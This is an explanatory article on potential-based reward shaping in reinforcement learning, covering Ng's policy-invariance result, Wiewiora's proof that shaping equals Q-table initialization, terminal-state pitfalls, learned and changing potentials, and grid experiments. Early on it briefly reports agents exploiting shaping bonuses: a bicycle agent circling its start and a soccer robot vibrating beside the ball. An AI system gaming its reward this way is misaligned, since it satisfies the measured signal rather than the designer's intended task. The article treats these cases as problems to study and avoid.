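# How much learning speed is lost by restricting learned rewards to potential-based forms

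## Reward shaping, potential functions and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, according to a rule set by the task's designer. Reward shaping means adding an artificial reward so that the agent learns sooner. A designer can write this addition by hand or have an algorithm learn it. Either way, the addition may change which behaviour collects the most reward, and the agent then quickly learns the wrong thing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a family of additions, called potential-based, that cannot cause this problem. Using only that family may slow learning, since the agent might have learned faster with some of the rewards outside it. How much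 faster is partly a mathematical question but mostly an experimental one.

### A grid with a goal

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

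The example task is a grid of five by five cells. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are moving up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is the opposite corner. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish), and every other step gives 0. This is the task reward, which the designer uses to specify what they want and ultimately to judge the agent.

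A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the shortest route of 8 steps gets a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and one that wanders for 20 steps gets about 0.14. At γ = 1 every move in every cell would be worth 1, because the agent can always reach the goal later, and at γ = 0 only the final step would be worth anything. Murphy (2025) works through both extremes on a line of five cells in *Reinforcement Learning*.

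The optimal state value, V*, is the highest expected return from a state. Here it is 1 in a cell beside the goal, 0.9 two steps away, and 0.48 in the start corner. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return after taking a given action in a given state. Beside the goal, the correct Q-value is 1 for stepping into the goal and 0.81 for stepping away. An agent with correct Q-values has solved the task, because it only has to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

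Q-learning, a classic method for finding these numbers, keeps them in a table that typically starts at zero. After each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next cell. With a sparse task reward, one that is zero almost everywhere, the entries stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. An agent that moves at random in this grid needs about 107 moves on average to reach the far corner, and on arrival only the entry for the last move changes. A direct run to the goal after that carries the information back by only one cell.

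The problem is worse in real tasks. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, Randløv (1998) attributed slow learning partly to sparse feedback. The simulated cyclist's only feedback was a punishment for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could keep its balance.

### A bonus that misleads

The obvious remedy, a bonus for progress, can change the optimal policy. Suppose the designer of the grid adds 0.5 for each step that brings the agent closer to the goal, and nothing for a step away. An agent beside the goal collects 1.5 by entering it. If it instead steps away and back forever, it collects 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 2.37, so the optimal policy never enters the goal.

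Two agents learned to exploit their shaping rewards by repeating a loop in which the bonuses added up to more than zero. The first was trained by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first attempts. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the second, a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

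### Potential-based shaping

The cure is to take back on the way out what the agent gained on the way in. A potential function Φ gives every state one number, meant to say how promising the state is. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward of each step from state s to state s' the quantity

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Height on a hill is a fair analogy: a walker who returns to the same spot has gained no height, whatever the route. The exact statement follows from adding up the discounted bonuses of an episode. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, they are

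(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every intermediate state cancels in this way, however long the episode, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For an episode of N steps,

shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

In the grid, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal divided by 8, so that the start corner has potential −1 and the goal has 0. Every episode that reaches the goal from the start now has a return exactly 1 higher than before. The 8-step route earns 1.48 and the 20-step route 1.14, so the difference between them is unchanged. The agent that shuttles beside the goal forever collects bonuses totaling 0.125, compared with a return of 1.125 for entering the goal.

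Klassen sets out a second derivation of the same result, using Q-values. The Bellman equation defines the optimal value of an action as its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it does not change their ranking. The set of optimal policies therefore stays the same, a property called policy invariance. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of any policy, not only an optimal one, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

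Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Murphy cites a 2003 theorem that, for a tabular learner, potential-based shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial values.

### Where episodes end

The shaped return has two extra terms, which depend on the potentials of the first and last states. The agent's actions can't affect the first state, but they decide where the episode ends, so the last state's potential can change which policy is optimal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent can move from one state to either of two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the reward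 of 100. With shaping, it compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, and prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

The remedy is to set Φ to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. The shaped return of every episode then equals its task return minus Φ(first state), which is constant for a given start state. Dropping the bonus on the final step, as Grześ had earlier proposed, fails because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

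Time limits complicate this. Grześ's rule also covers episodes cut off by a time limit, so the final step of such an episode earns −Φ(s), which is a large bonus if the potentials are large negative numbers. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) saw some runs in a grid get stuck for this reason, with the agent oscillating into a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) kept the potential at the time limit instead of setting it to zero. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the sum is then off by at most 4% of the largest potential.

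Their experiments also show how little the guarantee covers while the agent is still learning. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap crosses a nine-by-nine grid. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with reward 0, and because lava is a terminal state, its potential is zero. Elsewhere the potential Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. An agent halfway to the goal therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for stepping towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, and dying is never optimal. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with shaping, compared with 23% without it.

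### Learning the reward

The potentials so far came from a designer who knew where the goal was. A learned reward is instead a function with adjustable parameters, usually tuned by bilevel optimization. In the inner loop, an ordinary agent trains on the learned reward for a set number of steps. The outer loop scores the resulting policy by the task reward alone, changes the parameters to raise that score, and runs the inner loop again. It can find the change by differentiating through the agent's updates or by trying many candidates and keeping the best. Murphy describes a 2020 method of this kind by Hu and colleagues, in which the outer loop learns how strongly to weight a ready-made bonus for each state and action. The weighted bonus is in general not potential-based, even if the ready-made one is.

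An unrestricted learned reward for the five-by-five grid has 96 parameters, one for each of four moves in each of the 24 cells other than the goal. Restricting the outer loop to a potential leaves 24, one per cell. A potential also cannot distinguish between two actions with the same result, such as the two moves into the wall from the start corner, or make any route to the goal permanently more attractive than the task reward already makes it.

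The restriction also limits what the outer loop can achieve. If each inner agent trained until it found the optimal policy, every Φ would give the same score and the outer loop would have nothing to learn. An outer loop over potentials can therefore improve the score only by making the agent perform better at the point where its training stops. An unrestricted reward can also change which policy is optimal, which may help an agent that could never carry out the original optimal policy, for instance because it sees only part of the maze. But an outer loop that scores short training runs can then settle on a reward whose optimal policy is bad, because the problem would appear only in longer runs.

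Researchers often use "intrinsic reward" both for a reward added to the task reward and for one that replaces it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates the two. A potential-based reward makes sense only as an addition, because on its own it would give every finished episode from a given start the same return. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantee is for a potential that does not change over time. The guarantee therefore does not cover an outer loop that revises Φ during an agent's training, although Grześ cites work in which learning with changing potentials is still possible under mild conditions.

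### The cost of the restriction and how to measure it

The loss in learning speed from the restriction is the difference between the speed with the best unrestricted reward and the speed with the best potential-based reward, for the same learner and amount of training. This loss cannot be negative, because the unrestricted rewards include all the potential-based ones. A measured loss can be negative if the unrestricted search missed the best reward.

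Learning speed can be measured in several ways. One measure is the number of steps until the agent reaches a threshold, such as success in 80% of episodes. Another is the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent performs well early and continues to do so. A third is the return at the end of a fixed training budget. These measures can disagree. An agent that reaches 80% early and stays there does better on the threshold measure than a slower agent that eventually reaches 100%, but has a lower final return. Some runs also never reach the threshold, and the experimenter must decide what number to record for them. All of these measures must be computed from the task reward, because a shaped return includes a constant that depends on Φ.

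Khabibullaev and Dandekar's main measure was the area under the success curve, scaled from 0 to 1. Their agent was a neural network whose input was limited to a seven-by-seven patch of its surroundings. It trained for 3 million steps, with ten runs for each kind of reward. One task had the line of lava, and the other had an ordinary wall with a gap.

| Added reward | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.56 |
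| Potential from straight-line distance | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Potential from shortest path | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Bonus for approaching, no charge for retreating | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers help distinguish three losses in learning speed. The definition above covers only the loss caused by the potential-based form, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), itself. The table's last row uses the same straight-line distances as the second row but without that form, and none of the 20 agents learned either task. The form therefore helped a great deal here, but this is weak evidence about how much speed the restriction loses, because a bonus that encourages the agent to walk in circles is far from the best unrestricted reward.

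The difficulty of finding a good potential is separate from any loss caused by the potential-based form. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.60, although both have the same form. Computing the shortest-path potential required a map of the whole grid, which the agent never saw. The natural ideal is Φ = V*, which makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero, but anyone who knows V* has already solved the task. An experiment comparing the straight-line potential with a carefully tuned unrestricted reward might well find a wide gap, but a better Φ would have closed some of it, so the form would not account for the whole gap.

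The outer loop also uses training steps. If it trains 1,000 agents for a million steps each, and the reward it finds saves every later agent half a million steps, it takes 2,000 later agents to recover the steps used in the search. Potentials and unrestricted rewards both require this outer-loop training. The comparison can leave it out only if both searches get the same number of outer-loop steps, and even then the search over 24 numbers may come closer to its best result than the search over 96.

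## The 2003 theorem: potential-based shaping equals a choice of starting values

Instead of starting a Q-learning table at zero, a designer can fill it with guesses, with higher numbers for states that look promising. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this is equivalent to giving the agent a bonus for moving to promising states, provided the bonus is potential-based.

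### The two theorems

Wiewiora compared two learners. The shaped learner starts with any table Q₀(s, a) and receives the potential-based bonus F on top of the task reward at every step. The initialized learner starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Both use the same discount factor γ and learning rate α, which sets how far a table entry moves at each update.

Theorem 1 applies when both learners process the same sequence of experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, the task reward and the next state. Every entry then changes by the same amount in both tables, so the initialized learner's table always equals the shaped learner's table plus Φ(s).

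Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if its action probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the Q-values there. By Theorem 2, if the two learners have had the same experiences and use the same advantage-based policy, they have identical probabilities for their next action.

Most common policies qualify. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and an ε-greedy agent does the same except that it picks at random with a small probability ε. Adding 10 to every Q-value in a state doesn't change how either agent chooses. A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ sets how random the choice is. Adding 10 multiplies every term by exp(10/τ), which cancels when the terms are divided by their sum to get probabilities. A policy that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values would not qualify. It would pick between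 actions with values of 1 and 3 with probabilities of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both values would change the probabilities to 46% and 54%.

Theorem 2 covers only the next action after a shared history, but it can apply again after each step. At the start neither learner has any history, so their first actions have the same probabilities. If they draw the same action and the environment responds in the same way, they share a history of one step, so their second actions also have the same probabilities. Two such learners running on the same random numbers would therefore take the same actions at every step.

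### The proof

Write Q for the shaped learner's table and Q' for the initialized learner's table. Let ΔQ and ΔQ' be the total changes in an entry since the start, so that

Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + ΔQ(s, a)

Q'(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ'(s, a).

After an experience, each learner adds α times an error to the entry for (s, a). The error is the gap between what the step suggests the entry should be and what it is. With max Q(s', ·) for the highest entry in the next state, the errors are

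shaped error = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)

initialized error = r + γ max Q'(s', ·) − Q'(s, a).

The proof is by induction on the number of experiences. Before the first one, ΔQ and ΔQ' are zero everywhere, so they are equal. Now assume that they are equal everywhere after some number of experiences, and take one more. Writing out Q' in the initialized learner's error, with ΔQ in place of ΔQ', gives

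r + γ max [Q₀(s', ·) + Φ(s') + ΔQ(s', ·)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same number for every action in s', so it does not affect which entry is highest and can come out of the maximum:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', ·) + ΔQ(s', ·)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a).

The sum inside the brackets is Q(s', ·), and the last two terms together are −Q(s, a), so the expression equals the shaped learner's error. Both learners therefore add the same amount to the same entry, ΔQ and ΔQ' remain equal, and Theorem 1 follows. Theorem 2 then follows because the two tables differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state.

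The equivalence holds from the first update, regardless of how good Φ is, whether the environment is random, or whether learning converges. The proof does require that Φ not depend on the action, because otherwise Φ could not be moved outside the maximum over actions.

### A worked example

One example is a chain of three states, A, B and the goal, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The potential is V*, which is 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 at the goal. The shaped learner starts with all Q-values at zero, while the initialized learner starts with 0.9 for both actions in A and 1 for both in B.

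Suppose the agent steps from B back to A. The shaped learner receives no task reward and a bonus of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. All its entries are zero, so its error is −0.19 and the entry for this step goes from 0 to −0.095. The initialized learner gets no bonus. The discounted value of A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its current entry is 1, so its error is also −0.19 and the entry goes from 1 to 0.905. The table shows the remaining steps until the agent reaches the goal.

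| Step | Task reward | Shaping bonus | Error of both learners | Shaped learner's entry | Initialized learner's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0 → −0.095 | 1 → 0.905 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.19 | −0.095 | −0.095 → −0.1425 | 0.905 → 0.8575 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B to goal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For both learners, the step from B to the goal now has a value 0.1425 higher than the step back to A, so a greedy agent of either kind moves to the goal.

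The last row depends on the goal having potential zero. Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at zero because no reward follows the end of an episode. A designer cannot add an offset there, so no starting table would match a nonzero potential at the goal. Müller and Kudenko derive the rule about terminal potentials from these starting values instead of from the sum of the bonuses.

### What a potential can do for a table

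Every potential is equivalent to adding one number per state to a tabular learner's starting values, so it can speed up learning only as much as that addition would. In the five-by-five grid, a potential adds the same number to the starting values of all four moves in a cell. A designer who knows the agent should go right from a certain cell cannot express this through that cell's potential. They can only give the cell to the right a higher potential than the other neighbors.

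The offset doesn't change how actions within a state compare, so it has no effect on the agent's first choice. It takes effect when the agent updates an entry, because the update uses the value of the next state. In the chain, an unshaped learner that starts with zeros learns nothing from stepping back from B to A. With V* as the potential, one such step pushes that entry below the alternative. The agent still has to make the mistake once, as it would with an unrestricted reward, because that reward also arrives only after the agent has acted.

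The more important difference from an unrestricted reward is that the effect of potential-based shaping fades during training. A table entry's starting value loses weight with every update, and at α = 0.5 only about a thousandth of it remains after ten updates. The shaped learner keeps receiving its full bonus, but the bonus's influence on its choices fades in the same way, because the shaped learner always chooses as the initialized learner would. An unrestricted reward changes the values the table converges to, so it can steer the agent for as long as training lasts.

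This also applies to learned potentials, as long as each agent in the inner loop has a table and keeps one Φ throughout its training. An outer loop that learns a potential for such agents is learning the table's starting values. It could write those values straight into the table and drop the bonus, as Wiewiora recommended for environments with discrete states.

### How much starting values matter

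Potentials can still matter a great deal under the theorem, because starting values can determine whether a task is feasible. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied agents that have to find a goal they know nothing about. Earlier work had concluded that such agents may need time exponential in the size of the problem, even when actions have no random effects. Koenig and Simmons proved that a small change, either using different starting values or penalizing every action, makes the problem tractable.

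The equivalence explains why both changes work. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of 1 in every state, which raises every starting value by 1. No true Q-value in the five-by-five grid is above 1, so this is optimistic initialization, in which the agent's values start at or above the true ones and fall as it tries moves. Its first move lowers one entry from 1 to 0.95 (again with α = 0.5), which leaves the three untried moves in that cell with higher values. The agent therefore works through the grid systematically instead of wandering. The match is not exact on the final step, where a true potential would subtract 1 and the penalty subtracts only 0.1. Müller and Kudenko warn that, for this reason, adding a constant to all rewards can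 change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the same potential is very useful or useless, depending on the starting values. An agent descends a binary tree with H levels, choosing one of two branches at each, and only one leaf gives a reward, which is 1. An ε-greedy learner whose values start at zero needs a number of episodes exponential in H, because no value changes until it happens to reach that leaf. If the potential is 1 for every state on the correct path below the root and 0 for all others, and there is no discounting, shaping adds a reward of 1 for a correct first move and −1 if the agent later leaves the path.

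If the shaped learner starts with zeros, it needs at most on the order of H/ε episodes to find the path. Whenever it leaves the path, the entry for that move falls to −1 while the alternative is still at 0, so the learner does not repeat the mistake. If it starts with −1 in every entry, the wrong move and the untried move both end up at −1. The entries then don't distinguish the two moves, and the learner needs around 2^(H−2) episodes, which is about 262,000 for a tree of 20 levels.

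Dann and colleagues conclude that the benefit of shaping here comes from optimistic or pessimistic starting values, not from better ε-greedy exploration. They support this with a more general result about their measure of how easily ε-greedy exploration finds an improvement on the current policy. When values are stored in a table, the measure depends only on the policies' returns. The potentials they consider don't change those returns, so they don't change the measure either. This agrees with Wiewiora's theorem, though they reached it by a different argument.

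They also consider a reward that is not potential-based, which gives 1/H for every correct move along the path. As the tree gets deeper, their measure shrinks only in proportion to 1/H with this reward, but exponentially with the reward at the leaf, whether or not the potential is added. However, the measure does not account for starting values, and the potential already made learning fast when the table started with zeros. Adding 1 to the potential of every state in the tree cancels starting values of −1, so a learner that starts with −1 then behaves exactly like one that starts with zeros. Müller and Kudenko proposed a constant shift of this kind for cases where the designer cannot easily set the starting values. They had found that in a 25-by-25 grid, starting values of 1 or −1 kept an agent from converging within 100,000 steps even with V* as its potential. In the tree, then, the unrestricted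 reward is not exponentially faster than the best potential, and the designer must already know the path to construct either one.

Starting values also account for part of a result by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. They trained tabular agents in four small grids where wind pushes the agent off course. The unshaped agent learned the optimal move in at most 3% of states, and the agent shaped with their potential learned it in 70% to 90%. But the unshaped algorithm, Q-UCB, sets every starting value to the maximum episode length, here 15 or 20, on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary step in these grids had a reward of −0.1. Li and colleagues attribute the unshaped agent's poor performance mainly to this assumption and the overly optimistic starting values. Comparing the shaped agent with an unshaped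 one that had more sensible starting values would have been a better test of the potential.

### Where the theorems apply

Wiewiora proved the theorems for Q-learning and stated that they extend to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which also update estimates using later estimates. Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest Q-value. Φ(s') is the same for every action, so the algebra still works and is even simpler. The theorems also hold with eligibility traces, which apply each error to recently visited entries as well as the latest one, because equal errors produce equal changes.

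These theorems are proved for learners that store their values in a table. Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open, but suggested that shaping might have an advantage there, since Φ can be any function of the state while the learner's own representation may be too coarse to represent it. Bahrpeyma likewise warns against assuming the equivalence for arbitrary learning rules, for policies that depend on absolute values, or for neural networks, which have no table of values to initialize.

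Li and colleagues go further and call the theorem's conditions unrealistically strict. They restate it for a fixed sequence of samples, as if the two learners had to be fed the same data. That criticism is too harsh for tabular learners with an ε-greedy policy, which generate the same data by themselves. It is fairer for their own algorithm. Besides adding the bonus, the algorithm caps the value of each state at its potential and scales its exploration term by the largest potential, so it differs from unshaped Q-UCB in more than its starting values. They prove a better bound on the reward it loses during learning, which for some state-action pairs grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth. That improvement is for all three changes combined, so it doesn't contradict Wiewiora's theorem.

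*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) shows that Wiewiora's equivalence also holds when several agents learn at once. Policy invariance holds only in a weaker form. Shaping can change which joint behavior the agents end up with, but it preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

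### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), removed the limit of one number per state by letting the potential depend on the action too. In one form of this potential-based advice the bonus is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the next action. The sum over an episode telescopes as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a) for the first action, which the agent does choose. The correct Q-values under the bonus are the original ones minus Φ(s, a), and their ranking within a state can change.

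Suppose a designer wants to recommend the step from B to the goal in the chain, and gives that step a potential of 0.5 and every other step a potential of 0. In B, the true Q-values are 1 for stepping to the goal and 0.81 for stepping back to A. With the advice, the correct values become 0.5 and 0.81, so an agent that takes the step with the highest value goes back to A instead of to the goal.

To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing, taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). That restores 1 and 0.81. Q-learning must also use this sum to pick the action a' in its update. The same algebra as in Wiewiora's proof shows that, with both changes, Q + Φ evolves exactly like the table of an ordinary Q-learner that started from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

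Advice can therefore reproduce any starting table, with a separate number for every move in every grid cell. With the optimal Q-values as Φ and a table of zeros, a greedy agent acts optimally from its first step, which no potential over states alone can achieve. But as Bahrpeyma notes, such advice is sound only if it also modifies the agent's choice of action, so a designer who controls only the reward cannot use it.

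### Potentials that change during learning

A learned potential may also change while the agent is training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance survives this if the bonus uses each potential as it stood when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time of arrival in s and t' the time of arrival in s'. The agent is credited with some number on entering a state and pays back that same number on leaving, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. The intermediate terms still cancel, and only the potential of the first state at the first moment remains.

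The equivalence with starting values does not hold when the potential changes during learning. In the chain, suppose Φ(A) rises from 0.9 to 1.5 just before the agent steps from B to A. The bonus is now 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35, and the shaped learner's entry for that step goes from 0 to 0.175. It now prefers stepping back to A over the untried step to the goal, which is still at 0. The change does not affect the initialized learner. Its entry falls from 1 to 0.905 as before, and it prefers the goal. Resetting its table whenever the potential changes would not help, since that would erase what it had learned. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no starting table can reproduce a changing potential in general, because nobody knows the later changes before learning begins.

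The ceiling on the speedup therefore does not apply to changing potentials, which can keep influencing exploration throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko's experiments do not measure how much this speeds up learning, because they used deliberately unhelpful potentials to test the guarantee. In a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps, they gave each cell a new random potential every time the agent entered it. In one version the potentials ranged from 0 to 50, and in the other from 0 to the cell's distance from the goal, which encourages the agent to move away from it. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, but more slowly than without shaping.

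In a two-agent game, similar random potentials happened to help. The agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, which earned 10 if they matched and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, they settled on the best outcome less than 10% of the time, and either kind of random potential raised that rate. The noise changed how they explored, which changed the equilibrium they reached.

Bahrpeyma adds two cautions about learned potentials. The first applies to agents that store past steps and learn from them again later, as many modern agents do. If the agent recomputes the potential of the state it entered with a newer Φ but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. Recomputing both with the current Φ is sound at that moment, but each revision of Φ slightly changes the shaped task. The second caution is that when potentials are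 computed from the learner's own value estimates or current policy, any invariance result applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state. In Bahrpeyma's view, such a result does not establish that the optimal policies of the original task are preserved.

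## A perfect potential in a grid: how large the speedup can be

The argument that the restriction slows learning only slightly is strongest when the potential is V*, the best return obtainable from each state. The reward for each step then shows whether that step was a mistake.

### From a delayed task to single steps

With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for action a in state s is

E[r + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − max Q*(s, ·).

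The expectation on the left is the correct Q-value of the action, Q*(s, a), and V*(s) is the highest correct Q-value in the state. The difference is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* and conclude that V* is the optimal potential for learning efficiency and for credit assignment (working out which of many steps earned a delayed reward).

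In the five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, the reward for every step towards the goal is 0. The reward is −0.19 for moving away from the goal from a cell beside it, and −0.048 for bumping into the wall in the start corner.

Suppose the table starts at zero and actions have no random effects. The entries for correct moves then stay at 0, and the entry for a wrong move drops below 0 the first time the agent tries it. Every cell has at least one entry at 0, so a greedy agent never makes the same mistake twice. A 25-by-25 grid has 1,296 wrong moves, 98 of them into walls. A bump wastes one step and a move away from the goal wastes two, so the agent wastes at most 2,494 steps over all its training. Without shaping, an agent that moves at random needs about 5,200 steps on average to cross the same grid once.

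Zou and colleagues' proof supports the claim about credit assignment better than the one about learning efficiency, because it doesn't compare V* with other rewards. They also note that the signs hold only on average when outcomes are random. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the correct action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. V*(s) is then 0.72, and the action gets +0.18 when it succeeds and −0.72 when it fails. A safe but worse action, which leads to a state worth 0.7, always gets −0.09. If the correct action fails on its first try, a greedy agent with a learning rate of 0.1 chooses the worse action 16 times before returning to the correct one. An unrestricted reward could remove the effect of luck by giving exactly 0 for the correct action and −0.09 for the other. The potential-based form therefore loses some learning speed in random environments, though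 only someone who knew the correct value of every action could write that unrestricted reward.

### Four starting values in the same grid

Müller and Kudenko tested V* as a potential in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from the top left to the bottom right corner, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Its learning rate was 0.1, and it made a random move 5% of the time. Every 500 steps, they measured the average length of ten evaluation runs. They varied only the initial value used to fill the agent's table of value estimates.

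The table below gives the results and the entries for two moves in the start corner after one try each. The entries assume γ = 0.95, the discount factor in their later grid experiments, so V* is about 0.09 in that corner.

| Starting value | Entry after a correct move | Entry after a bump into the wall | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.9946 | No convergence |
| 0 | 0 | −0.0004 | Fast convergence, slow to stabilize |
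| −0.01 | −0.00995 | −0.0104 | Fast and stable |
| −1 | −0.995 | −0.9954 | No convergence |

When every entry starts at 1, trying a move lowers its entry below those of untried moves. The agent therefore keeps switching, and the entries for right and wrong moves differ by less than a thousandth. Entries away from the goal lose only about 0.5% per update. The table has 2,496 entries, so 100,000 steps allow about 40 updates each, which leaves a typical entry near 0.8 when its correct value is 0 or slightly below. The agent even avoids the goal at first, because entering it lowers that move's entry from 1 to 0.9, since no further value follows the end of an episode, while a step in the opposite direction lowers its entry only to 0.985.

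A starting value of −1 has the opposite effect. In most of the grid, any move the agent has tried looks better than an untried one, so the agent repeats whatever it tried first. If it first bumped into the wall of the start corner, the entry for that move keeps rising towards −0.09 while the alternatives stay near −1. Only random moves interrupt the bumping, and each changes an entry very little.

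When all entries start at zero, the agent finds a good route quickly, but it can't distinguish a correct move it has already tried from a move it has never tried, because both entries are 0. This matters mostly in cells off its usual route. The evaluation runs also included 5% random moves, which pushed the agent into such cells, where it had not yet tried all the wrong moves.

A slightly negative initial value solves this problem. When the agent first finds a correct move in a cell, that move's value rises above those of the untried moves, so a greedy agent keeps choosing it. Müller and Kudenko print the initial value as 0.01, but it must be −0.01, because they call it pessimistic and argue for a number between zero and the mildest penalty for a wrong move. This range is narrow because the penalties shrink with distance from the goal. At γ = 0.95, the mildest penalty is about −0.0045, for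 bumping into the wall in the start corner. A value of −0.01 is just below the range, but it still separates the correct move from the wrong one on the first try.

By Wiewiora's theorem, lowering every starting value by 0.01 is the same as lowering the potential by 0.01 in every cell except the goal. When the table starts at zero, learning is therefore more efficient with V* − 0.01 as the potential than with V*.

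### Shifting the potential

The constant shift that Müller and Kudenko propose for designers who can't choose the starting values is

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r,

where Q_init is the starting value and r is the ordinary reward per step. The shift adds b to the reward of every step except the last one of an episode. For a table that starts at −1, with r = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is −0.05 and the potential rises by 1 everywhere except at the goal.

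They tested this in a grid with a potential based on distance to the goal, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and 250,000 training steps. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy only if b matched the starting value. With the wrong constant, it failed even though the potential correctly guided it toward the goal. An experiment that finds no benefit from potential-based shaping may also have used a wrong constant, so it is weak evidence about restricting rewards to potential-based forms unless the experimenter tried different shifts.

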